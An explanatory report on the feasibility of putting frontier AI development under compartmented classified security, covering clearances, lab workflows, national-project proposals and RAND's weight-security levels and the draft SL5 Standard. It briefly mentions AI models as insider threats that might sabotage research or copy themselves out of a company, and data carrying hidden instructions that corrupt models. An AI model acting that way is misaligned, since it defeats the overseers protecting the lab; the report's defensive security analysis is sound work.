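# Feasibility of running frontier AI development under compartmented classified security

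## How classified programs and frontier AI labs work

Frontier AI development is the training of the most capable AI models. A handful of companies, called frontier labs, do most of it, largely as commercial businesses. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Compartmented classified security is the system under which the United States built nuclear weapons and stealth aircraft. The government vets each person who works on a program and lets them see only the parts their task requires. Some officials, researchers and advisers want to bring the labs' most advanced work under this system to prevent rival states from stealing or sabotaging the models. Whether this is feasible depends a good deal on how classified programs and frontier labs work from day to day.

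### Classification, clearance and compartments

Presidents have set most of the rules for classified information by executive order, though Congress has legislated on parts of the subject, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. That order defines three levels by the harm to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The official who classifies the information must be able to identify or describe the damage.

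A clearance is the government's finding that it may trust a person with information up to a given level. A clearance alone does not give access. According to the IT Law Wiki, the order also requires the person to sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know the particular information. Need-to-know depends on the person's task, not rank, so a general with a Top Secret clearance is not entitled to see a Top Secret file that the general's job does not call for.

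Intelligence agencies narrow access further for sensitive compartmented information, which is mostly material that could expose their sources and methods. Each compartment has its own access list, and people may handle the material only in a room or building accredited as a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). Special access programs apply the same approach more widely, with stricter rules than the classification level alone requires. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, says access to these programs is decided separately from the clearance. Access typically requires a validated mission need, further vetting and a formal briefing known as a read-in, and a person can lose it while keeping the clearance. The Defense Department runs such programs for intelligence, military operations and acquisition, according to *Special Access Program* on AcqNotes, a guide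 to defense procurement. Acquisition includes the research, development and testing of new systems, so a secret AI program would most naturally fall there.

According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a program may contain compartments, which may contain sub-compartments, with individual projects at the lowest level. The government acknowledges some programs and keeps only their details secret. For others, their existence is itself classified, and for a few, known as waived programs, only eight senior members of the congressional defense committees may be told that they exist. A company with millions of users could hardly keep its existence secret, though one team inside it could.

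The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) has rules for nearly every part of the working day in a special access program. Before an engineer can start designing the cooling for a secret aircraft's engine, for example, her managers prepare a nomination package, security officers review it, and she may have to take a polygraph. The program then gives her a billet, which is one of a controlled number of places, and a read-in, where she learns what the program is for.

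Someone working on a classified program leaves her phone and smartwatch outside the door. A guard may inspect her bag on the way in and out. The rooms meet standards that limit stray electronic emissions, which an eavesdropper could otherwise pick up from outside. Her computer is air-gapped, meaning no network connects it to the outside world, so she cannot download a newer version of a software library. Typically a colleague downloads it on another machine, scans it for malicious code, gets approval for the transfer and carries it in on a disc.

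At eleven she needs to know how much heat her part must carry away, which depends on a sensor that another team is designing in a different sub-compartment. She and the sensor engineer both hold Top Secret clearances and work thirty feet apart, but neither has a need to know the other's work. So she asks a program manager who has access to both compartments, and she gets back a number without the reason for it. If she prints a drawing, she has to follow the manual's rules for copying it, accounting for it and destroying it. A visiting supplier has to give advance notice and may need an escort. She can say little at home about her work, and she has to report private holidays abroad. When she leaves the program, she will go through a debriefing and acknowledge it in writing.

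All this is slow, but it suits a product whose managers can divide the work in advance. The cooling engineer can work from a number because somebody has already decided how the cooling and the sensor fit together. AI research has much less of this structure.

### How an idea becomes a product at a frontier lab

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of a report that the AI security company wrote with the research institute RAND, defines them as the learnable parameters that encode the core intelligence of an AI. In training, software gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this a huge number of times on thousands of specialized chips, and later stages reward the model for good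 answers and completed tasks. Inference is using the finished weights to answer questions or carry out tasks. Training and inference both need the weights loaded onto chips, so a lab that serves customers from ten data centers has copies of its most valuable file in all ten. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

Besides model weights, a thief might want a lab's algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how it uses to build models. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, Thiergart (2025) called these insights much harder to secure because one can be a couple of lines of code. Someone can also memorize an insight and take it out of the building. Stolen weights give a thief one finished model, whereas stolen insights can speed up everything the thief builds afterwards, though they are less useful without chips.

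Suppose that a researcher at a frontier lab in 2026 suspects that a model would learn faster if it saw its training data in a different order, and she says so in a company chat channel. Someone on another team replies that they tried something similar in the spring and it failed, and a third person thinks they know why. None of them has established a need to know. The other team's reply could not have happened in the aircraft program, and no program manager could have arranged it in advance, because nobody knew the two pieces of work were connected until the message appeared. The classification rule is also hard to apply here. An official can describe the damage if an adversary obtains the weights of a leading model, but even the author of a half-formed idea in a chat channel cannot yet say whether it matters.

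Next she hands the work to AI agents, programs built on the lab's own models that write code, launch experiments and report back. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for October. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays (about 46 hours) per researcher per day, and the median researcher's daily usage was worth $2,400 at list prices. For more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once. Agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March.

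The mix of tasks changed over the period, so the increase may partly reflect researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. The numbers also measure running time rather than output, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out when OpenAI's figure stood at 3.1 workdays. Still, the dependence is real, and it extends well beyond research. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, median use grew 56-fold in the research department and 13-fold in the legal department between November 2025 and June 2026.

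Agents pose a problem for security officers because an agent that searches the whole code base for a researcher sees more of the company than the cooling engineer saw of her aircraft. Thiergart argued that labs should treat the models themselves as a new type of insider threat. Agents have also begun to contribute ideas, so an agent's logs may contain an algorithmic insight before any person knows of it. The Rundown AI reported that OpenAI staff interviewed by the company credited people with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, but said that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

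If the small experiments work, the researcher's team repeats them at larger scale, and the change goes into the training run for the next model. By then the work is running on computers outside the company's premises. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, a small staff for what it does, and the company depends on other firms for computing. Forkast listed its suppliers as including Amazon, Google, SpaceX, AMD, Microsoft's Azure and Volta, a seven-month-old startup that supplies capacity in Europe. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) cited $637 billion of computing commitments, with payments to SpaceX alone expected to reach $3.1 billion a month. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), put the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Any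 secret program that covered Anthropic's training runs would therefore have to include companies outside the lab.

Once a model is built, the lab sells it to many customers, whereas a stealth aircraft has one buyer, who already holds the clearances. Nearly 2,000 customers pay Anthropic $1 million or more a year. Nearly half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Fried noted that these three companies are also its investors, suppliers and competitors.

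### Three tests of feasibility

People who disagree about feasibility are often answering different questions, so it helps to separate an engineering test, a timing test and a competition test.

The engineering test is whether anyone can build the protective measures at all for systems of this size and kind. In May 2025 Thiergart listed as an open problem whether a lab could continue inference under Security Level 5, RAND's highest level, which is meant to thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states. She also asked what a radically simpler set of training software would look like, since every added component gives an attacker another way in. The cost of guards, vaults and vetting is unlikely to be the deciding factor. The Congressional Research Service put the government's total reported cost of security classification at $8.8 billion for fiscal year 2009, excluding the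 intelligence agencies, while Anthropic alone held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026. The harder part is protecting very large clusters of chips that have to keep exchanging data.

The timing test is whether the measures can be ready before the models that most need them. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry, which set out in 2025 to give US labs the option of Security Level 5 within three years, by about May 2028. She expects the incentive for sabotage to rise steeply once AI systems do much of AI research, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher. If both schedules held, the protection would arrive about two months after the automated researcher. Either date could slip, but a plan that begins with several years of construction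 or vetting starts out behind schedule, which is why Thiergart ruled out moving the supply chain to the United States or relying entirely on citizens.

A lab passes the competition test if it can still keep up with its rivals while living under the measures. Thiergart thinks that compartments as strict as those of typical US secret programs would carry "prohibitive productivity costs". She offered no measurement, but she wants the strongest security the labs can get, so she is not looking for reasons to avoid it. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing for Anthropic's stock offering, the company's core plan is to have AI help build better AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. On that reading, measures that took AI agents away from Anthropic's researchers would fail the competition test by the company's own account. Losing customers would also hurt quickly,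 since many of them pay by use, while the computing contracts require minimum payments for years.

The result also depends on who the rivals are. An American lab that adopts strict secrecy alone falls behind the others. If the government imposes the same rules on all of them, none is at a disadvantage to the others, and only foreign competitors matter. It is unclear how fast those competitors would move without stolen American work.

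A plan has to pass all three tests, and passing one can make another harder to pass. An isolated site with a few hundred cleared citizens may be possible to build and quick to set up, but still produce worse models than an open lab. A design that spares researchers most of the inconvenience may take too long to invent.

### Four degrees of secrecy

Proposals for secret AI development also differ in how much of the lab they would change. The mildest proposal is a hardened private company. It still sells to the public and hires anyone the law allows, but it locks down its weights, monitors its staff and agents closely, and limits who can see its best methods. None of its work is classified, so the company decides who gets access, and anyone who leaks information can be pursued under contracts, trade-secret law and export rules.

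Defense contractors have run secret units inside their companies for decades. The Department of Defense's manual applies to contractors whose work requires access to its special access programs, and it has separate provisions for their program managers and for visits between contractors. An AI lab could in principle move its most sensitive research into a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) while the rest of the company kept selling products. The cleared staff could use ideas from the open side, but they could not freely answer questions in the company chat. A number of uncleared colleagues would also already know whatever the unit declared secret on its first day.

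In a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory such as Los Alamos, the government owns the site and funds the work, while a contractor hires the staff and runs the lab. An AI company could be the contractor in such an arrangement. The government would then decide who gets access and would presumably control the model weights too, so any commercial product would need its permission.

The furthest step would be a single government project that put the leading labs' researchers, chips and model weights under one command. Both advocates and critics tend to compare it to the Manhattan Project. It would end the race among American labs but not the race with foreign ones. The government would also take on the labs' financial commitments. SpaceX and Anthropic can each cancel their agreement with 90 days' notice, according to Fried, but much of the rest of the $637 billion is in contracts that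 Anthropic cannot cancel. If the government took over the work and shut out paying customers, it would need another source for that money.

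## The case for state-level secrecy and its critics

Several proposals published in 2024 and 2025 brought the comparison with the Manhattan Project into the policy debate. Commentators tend to group them together, although one contains no call for secrecy.

### Four proposals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later started an AI hedge fund, published a book-length essay series, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. According to Fortune (2025), he wanted it to rouse elite opinion about AI as the diplomat George Kennan's "Long Telegram" had about the Soviet Union. The essays concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. To keep both from China, Aschenbrenner wanted air-gapped data centers for both training and serving models. Researchers would work in SCIFs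 under constant monitoring, and nobody could run code without several people's approval.

In a later essay, *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the government would take charge by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He presented this mainly as a forecast, though he also called it the only sane option. He thought the labs might work with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, through contracts or a joint venture, and did not expect literal nationalization.

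The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) has much less detail. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China, and its role is only advisory. Its twelve members voted unanimously for the report, and the first of their 32 recommendations is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Under this recommendation, the executive branch would get the authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. The defense secretary would also give AI supplies a DX rating, which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue.

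The recommendation uses the Manhattan Project's name and calls for similar priority, but it doesn't mention clearances, compartments or guarding model weights. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios in early 2025 that the program would have to consist of contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch.

Congress does not appear to have created the program. Lawmakers were busy with a budget bill when Kuiken spoke to Axios. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) still cited it only as a recommendation, nearly two years after the commission made it.

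*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), from the consultancy Gladstone AI, is the most elaborate plan. It draws on a year of work and more than 100 interviews with lab researchers, former special forces operators, intelligence professionals and others. Harris and Harris propose a new data center designed for security from the start, research sites far from cities where eavesdroppers can hide, a better clearance process that could admit some foreigners, and operations to slow China's program. Most of the energy, defense and security specialists they consulted doubted that the government could run frontier research day to day, so they would have it supervise the project, probably through the Department of Energy, and work in partnership with the labs.

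Sella Nevo, a RAND researcher who helped define the security levels, made a more limited proposal in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025). The government would spend two or three years developing the means to reach that level, without requiring anyone to use them yet. Labs could carry on much as they do now until their models became important enough to lock down. After small pilots, the government would build secure data centers for tens of billions of dollars and run them through partnerships like those at the national laboratories. The labs would remain private companies with stronger security, and could use the government's data centers if they needed to.

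### The argument they share

Leaving aside the commission, whose recommendation is about speed, the proposals rest on much the same argument. Set out as premises, it runs:

1. Advanced AI will be decisive for national power.
2. Rival states can steal it.
3. A theft would erase the American lead.
4. AI companies will not, or cannot, prevent the theft alone.
5. A lab can still move fast under state-level protection.

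The conclusion is that the United States should put its most advanced AI development under state-level protection. Nevo needs only a weaker first premise, since an option is worth investing in even if AI only might become decisive. For the others, the conclusion does not quite follow even if all five premises are true, because protection could have drawbacks besides slowness, such as provoking China or giving too much power to a few people. Critics of a single national project mostly focus on those drawbacks.

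### How decisive AI would be

Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of months could decide a military conflict, and that superintelligence will probably make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) argued that his claims about the imminence of AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. That objection is much weaker now that OpenAI's agents complete many research tasks unaided and the company has a target date for a fully automated researcher. Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on such a researcher, although it is not itself a weapon.

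A better objection now is that AI, unlike a bomb, gets much of its value from being used by businesses, hospitals and armies. A country that used the second-best model everywhere might therefore gain more than one that kept the best model secret. Gibbons cites two experts who see no nuclear parallel to publicly releasing a general capability that users can improve.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give the best answer to this in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They agree that economic power will depend partly on how many AI chips a country has for running its models. But they think superintelligence could speed up all later military invention, so that its sole owner might overwhelm other states as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs.

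The premise is therefore strongest for work such as cyberattack and weapons research, where a lead of a few months can matter a great deal, and weaker for general prosperity. This is a better argument for guarding particular capabilities very closely than for closing off a whole company.

### Whether rivals can steal it, and how hard they would try

Public evidence of theft is stronger for code than for weights. A Google engineer pasted the company's AI source code into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his own account, according to an indictment quoted in *Situational Awareness*. Harris and Harris go much further, writing that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. Lab insiders told them foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. A former OpenAI researcher described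 two flaws that together would have let someone reach the company's most valuable weights and copy them out undetected. He said managers had known of the flaws and left them unfixed for months.

Nearly all these witnesses are anonymous, and Harris and Harris blacked out parts of their report, so outsiders can check very little of it. Defenders can fairly reply that successful espionage leaves no public trace, and Aschenbrenner thinks investigators caught the Google engineer only because he made other careless mistakes. But the same reply could be used to excuse almost any claim about spying. The premise requires only that a capable state could steal the weights if it tried, which is easy to believe because the file fits on a pocket-sized drive. It is much less certain that any state has already done so.

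It is also unclear how hard China would try. Critics of the commission pointed out that its full report of nearly 800 pages mentions AGI only where it recommends racing for it, and gives no evidence that China is in the race. They recalled the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned of a Soviet missile lead that did not exist. Some also feared that talking about a race with China would cause one.

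Aschenbrenner conceded in 2024 that China was probably not yet making its most extreme efforts. A year later, Harris and Harris pointed to a Chinese AI investment plan that they valued at $275 billion after adjusting for lower Chinese prices. They also cited reports that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had made some employees hand in their passports. This evidence shows that China takes AI seriously and guards its own secrets, but it does not show a national rush to superintelligence. Kuiken said in the Axios interview that the United States should assume China's progress will surprise it.

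That is a sensible way to plan, but it can be expensive. China has ordinary commercial reasons to steal from American labs whether or not it is racing, and good corporate security might be enough to stop ordinary theft. The less China cares about AGI specifically, the longer the labs can wait before paying for Security Level 5. This is roughly why Nevo wants the option of a lockdown rather than an immediate one.

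### What a theft would cost

Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year. At that rate, four years of secrets would be equivalent to having about a hundred times as many chips. Researchers told Harris and Harris that some individual insights could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. Aschenbrenner fears the theft of a model's weights most if the model can do AI research, because China could immediately use it to develop a successor.

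However, a thief needs chips to use stolen weights or algorithms. Harris and Harris accept that the United States could stay ahead after a theft of weights if it had more computing power to run the same model. They also advise readers to assume that China already knows every algorithmic secret the American labs hold. If that is true and the American labs are still ahead, something else must explain their lead, most likely chips. Harris and Harris instead say that an unsecured country has no lead to lose. But they also call Chinese labs genuine contenders even without espionage, and credit DeepSeek with three techniques that together raised efficiency more than tenfold, which DeepSeek then published. A rival that can develop such techniques will work out some of the guarded secrets for itself.

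Aschenbrenner has a good reply: a lead can matter without being total. A lab that is one or two years ahead could stop for six months to make a dangerous system safe, while a lab that is one or two months ahead could not. So the third premise still holds if "erase" is changed to "shorten". The benefit of secrecy then depends on how long the lead would otherwise have lasted, and secrecy cannot protect the part of the lead that rivals would eliminate through their own research.

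### Whether companies could manage alone

Nevo gives two reasons why companies will spend too little on security. First, they bear only a fraction of the harm from poor security. If a foreign state plants a backdoor to use in wartime, for example, the company's peacetime profits do not suffer. Second, a lab that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that do not. Consistent with this, Nevo found the labs' public commitments in 2025 weak. For models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, Google DeepMind planned a level of security that would not stop a cybercrime syndicate or an insider. OpenAI had committed to no specific measures for comparable models.

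A rule that bound every lab equally would deal with both problems without classifying anything, but Aschenbrenner thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow once AI began improving itself from week to week. More importantly, he claims that companies could not stop a determined state even if they wanted to, because only a government can threaten leakers with prison, vet staff intensively, and draw on the National Security Agency's knowledge of how states attack. He cites an unnamed security expert who thought that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably steal the weights if it made them its top priority. The expert estimated that getting the probability below 10% would more or less require a government project.

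Some of Aschenbrenner's own examples weaken his case for state-level secrecy. He observes that quantitative trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation, and his list of what spies have stolen includes 22 million security clearance files from the US government. But trading firms do not usually have to withstand a major power's best intelligence officers, so his case seems right for the most serious attacks and doubtful for the rest.

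The argument also does not establish the need for a classified project. Labs may need the state's help, but the government could warn them about specific threats and send its own hackers to test their defenses while the research stayed in private hands and unclassified. Harris and Harris, like Nevo, recommend both measures.

### The dispute over a single national project

Hendrycks and colleagues accept most of the argument so far. They think AI is central to national security and want governments to keep the weights of the most advanced models away from terrorists and rogue states. But they reject a single American project to build superintelligence. They picture it as a desert compound, visible to satellites and vulnerable to attack, where a large fraction of the top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals.

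*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that China would try to stop a US Manhattan Project for AI before it succeeded. China would start with spying, then corrupt training runs through hackers or insiders, and might eventually bomb the data centers. The paper calls this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction, and says it should deter any state from a bid for dominance. Putting the data centers underground could make construction take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in.

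This is an argument against too much secrecy as well as against a national project. Deterrence of this kind works only if each side can see roughly what the other is building and could stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore favor inspections and suggest formal understandings not to fortify large data centers. If a lab were so well compartmented that foreign intelligence services could not tell what it was training, Beijing might assume the worst and act on that assumption.

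Harris and Harris reply that the danger already exists. American labs openly say that they are trying to build superintelligence, and a computing cluster of the necessary size would use too much electricity to hide. Harris and Harris consider sabotage just as likely if the work stays private. Their reply is only half convincing. A company selling a chatbot looks less like a weapons program than a guarded compound does, and they want their project to protect American work and also to hold China back, which is what China would fear.

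Other critics worry more about who would be in charge. Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies to the American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, to show how dangerous it is to give one person so much responsibility. Merging the labs would make this worse in one respect, since no second lab would remain as a counterweight. Harris and Harris, who favor stronger government involvement, share the worry. They write that a political appointee on a four-year term might have more power than any leader in history.

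Aschenbrenner answers that leaving superintelligence to private executives would be worse. He argues that the government at least has courts, elections and generals who may refuse an illegal order, whereas the special governance arrangements of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested". He wants Congress involved and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. He rejects the alternative of having several labs check one another, saying that nobody controls nuclear weapons by giving many companies their own arsenals. That comparison works only if a frontier model is like an arsenal, so it depends heavily on the first premise.

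Compartments would make his safeguards harder to operate. Oversight needs informed outsiders, and compartmented security is meant to limit their number. In a waived program, only eight members of Congress are informed. Harris and Harris recognize the conflict and suggest requiring several people to approve major decisions, letting overseers speak directly to researchers, and protecting whistleblowers. They also admit that nobody has experience designing oversight for anything like this.

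By 2026, some calls for state control had little to do with espionage. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) objected to leaving such a dangerous technology with oligarchs. In *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported that President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were both open to partial government ownership. But ownership and secrecy are separate. The government could hold shares in a lab that published everything, and private contractors already do classified work.

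### The fifth premise

Aschenbrenner defends the fifth premise by arguing that if security slows American labs by 10%, the country still keeps 90% of its algorithmic progress as an advantage over its rivals, whereas it keeps none if everything is stolen. The 10% is an illustration and isn't based on any measurement. The comparison also leaves out how fast rivals advance on their own. If Chinese labs could advance at 70% of the present American pace without stealing anything, American labs slowed to 90% of their present pace would still pull ahead, but at 60% they would lose ground every year even if nothing leaked.

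Harris and Harris say that falling behind because security slows the work would be just as bad as falling behind through theft, and they want investment in tools that make highly secure work less disruptive. The size of the slowdown would depend on what the security measures require of the people who build models.

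## What Security Level 5 demands

Two documents describe in detail what it would take to protect a frontier model from a state's best spies. RAND's full 2024 report, which Irregular summarized, defines five levels of security for model weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) turns the highest level into a draft list of what a lab would have to build, buy and enforce.

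### RAND's attackers and levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and compiled 38 ways to get at a model's weights. Many are common methods of computer crime, such as guessing passwords, tricking employees or exploiting outdated software. A few are specific to AI, such as distillation, training a new model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. Others involve little hacking. A spy can bribe or blackmail an engineer, get a job at the company, pick up stray emissions from its machines, or tamper with equipment before delivery. The list also includes armed break-ins and military takeover.

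RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by their resources:

1. Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random.
2. Professional hackers who make a moderate effort.
3. Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
4. Leading state hacking groups on standard operations, which the top countries can run more than 100 times a year.
5. The most capable states, on the handful of operations they care about most.

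Experts then estimated the chance that one operation by each class would succeed with each method against an ordinary technology company. They gave a criminal syndicate at most a 20% chance of planting an employee, a standard state operation 40% to 60%, and a top-priority operation more than 80%. These figures are rough averages of opinion. By these estimates, eight of the 38 methods are practical only for the top two classes, so a company can be secure by ordinary standards and still have little defense against some of the methods a state would try.

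Each security level corresponds to one class of attacker. A system at Level 3, for example, can likely stop criminal syndicates and insiders. RAND is more cautious about Level 5, where it requires only that someone could "plausibly" claim the system would stop most top-priority operations. The contrast between the upper levels, in RAND's benchmarks, looks like this:

| | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
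|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights sit | A few centrally managed locations | Dedicated machines, physically separate from other systems | A completely isolated network, or tamperproof devices that run the model but cannot release its weights |
| Data that may leave | Caps on some ways of working with the weights | A hardware cap on all connections, such as 5% of the weights' size a year | At most 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network, by any route |
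| Software | An inventory of everything on company machines | Only applications that pass a thorough security review | In-house software, or software from an extremely reliable source |
| Hardware | Reputable suppliers | Audited devices, and chips that decrypt the weights only inside a protected area | Mathematical proof that key components work correctly |
| Site | Guards or locks at all times, with regular sweeps for intruders | No phones or laptops near the weights | Armed guards, frequent inspections of every device, and protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information |
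| People | Two people to approve changes to sensitive code | Staff monitoring like that for US nuclear weapons workers | Nobody works with the system alone, and people who handle sensitive material get personal protection |
| Independent layers of defense | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. A layer of defense counts as independent only if the security team believes it would hold after all the others had failed. Level 5 puts security ahead of keeping the system running. If staff lose the key to the weights, nobody can recover the weights, and if a critical service breaks down, engineers are not allowed to plug in an outside device to fix it.

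Level 4 would already require AI companies to work very differently. RAND expected popular machine learning software to fail the security review because it depends on so many other packages. A lab would have to secure all of them, at great effort, or write its own. In 2024, RAND judged that achieving Level 5 was "currently not possible" and that a company would probably need help from national security agencies.

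### How far the experts disagreed

RAND's experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed more about the higher ones. At the extremes, some thought the Level 3 measures would be enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could ever significantly hinder a top-priority state operation. The most controversial measures were those likely to seriously harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Some experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless a lab cut the number of people with access to them to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

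Most of the cost of Level 5 is wasted if the optimists are right, and if the pessimists are right, it might defeat lesser attacks but not the ones it is meant to stop. Public evidence cannot settle which side is right, because nobody has built a Level 5 lab to attack and because, according to many of RAND's national security interviewees, most of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

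Still, past breaches weaken the optimists' case. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear program among the organizations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. It's hard to see why a company with ordinary corporate defenses would do better against the same kind of attacker.

Level 5 requires equipment that nobody yet makes, so the claim in *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) that the novelty of frontier AI "does not demand novel security practices" does not hold at that level. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He was speaking to a congressional subcommittee about AI and cybersecurity in general. The practices he listed, such as access controls, penetration testing and continuous monitoring, are sound, and most of them appear in RAND's lower levels.

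### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force that Thiergart co-leads is a project of a private nonprofit. Version 0.1 of its draft standard, released in March 2026, contains 43 controls, all adapted from a catalogue published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. These cover only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips, and a complete standard would add many more. The contributors listed in the acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, though being listed does not imply endorsement.

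Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. The attacker spends years on the operation, with a budget of up to $1 billion and the infrastructure and access that its state has built up over decades. That budget is about one six-hundredth of what Anthropic has committed to spend on computing, so the operation would be cheap for a state that had the chips to use a stolen model.

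RAND's report covers only the theft of weights. The standard is also meant to protect the research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, and to prevent sabotage. Its scope includes the risk that models might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company, though this version has no measures specific to that risk.

All work on protected models happens on an air-gapped network. The network can link several sites, including an office in San Francisco, but every room with access has to meet the same physical security rules. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data.

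This network contains smaller zones called **weight enclaves**. Any system that accesses the weights has to run in one, whether it is used to train the model, answer questions with it or examine its inner workings. Each enclave must fit inside a single facility and may not have a direct network connection to another enclave. To move a model between enclaves, a lab has to carry it on an encrypted drive. These restrictions could rule out training one model across several sites, at least with current methods.

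**Signed code.** An enclave runs only software that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers cannot open an interactive session there. The rules are looser in the rest of the isolated network, where a model can write and run experiments on confined machines without a full human review of the code. This concession is sensible because automated AI research is the main use Thiergart and colleagues envision. The looser rules don't help researchers whose experiments need direct access to the weights.

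**Buildings.** The facilities follow some of the government's rules for SCIFs. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous soundproof barrier, with shielding against radio emissions and no windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that admits one person at a time. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned. At least two people from the highest of the standard's five vetting tiers must be present at all times. Racks that hold protected models need further shielding of 100 decibels, which cuts the power of an escaping signal to a ten-billionth. Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether the racks need quite that much.

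In an ordinary server, a general-purpose processor called the host manages the AI chips and can often read their memory. A hacker who takes over the host may therefore be able to read the weights. Under the standard, the AI chip would decrypt the weights only internally, block the host from its memory, encrypt what it sends to other chips and detect physical tampering. Before receiving any data, it would prove its identity and that it is running approved software. An attacker might still combine several approved operations, each harmless alone, into a sequence that leaks the weights.

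**Supply chain.** The lab has to vet its suppliers, pass its requirements down to their subcontractors, and inspect critical parts with methods such as X-rays. Thiergart and colleagues treat data as a supply too, because text from the internet can carry hidden instructions or examples that corrupt a model. All outside data must therefore wait in a separate area until automated screening clears it, and people review whatever it flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is inadequate against sophisticated attackers.

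### The limit on outgoing data

The most distinctive control is a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. It exploits the one respect in which weights are hard to steal, which is their size. If *S* is the size of the weights and *B* the fastest rate at which data can get out, the time needed to copy them all is

*T* = *S* / *B*

A link of 10 gigabits a second carries 1.25 billion bytes a second, so an attacker could copy out a 2-terabyte model (2 trillion bytes) in 1,600 seconds, or under half an hour. At 100 kilobytes a second, it would take 20 million seconds, or about 231 days. By then the lab would probably have a better model, and its security team would have had months to notice the theft.

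A thief may not need every byte, however. RAND points out that a model can still perform well when each weight is stored in a shorter, less precise form, and that part of a model might be useful alone. It advises labs to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the actual one. The times for the same model are then:

| Limit on outgoing data | All 2 terabytes | If 200 gigabytes is enough |
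|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | Under 3 minutes |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 231 days | 23 days |
| 50 gigabytes a month (RAND, Level 5) | 40 months | 4 months |
| 5% of the weights a year (RAND, Level 4) | 20 years | 2 years |

RAND's Level 5 figure is less strict than its Level 4 example for any model smaller than 12 terabytes. A Level 5 lab must still meet both, and the monthly cap also counts discs and paper. Thiergart and colleagues set no figure and leave each lab to choose one that suits its model and the attackers it needs to defend against.

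Such a limit is valuable because it still works when other defenses fail. Even if hackers take over every computer in the enclave without anyone noticing, they cannot get the data out any faster. RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits of this kind. Some thought they were extremely useful and barely disruptive, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

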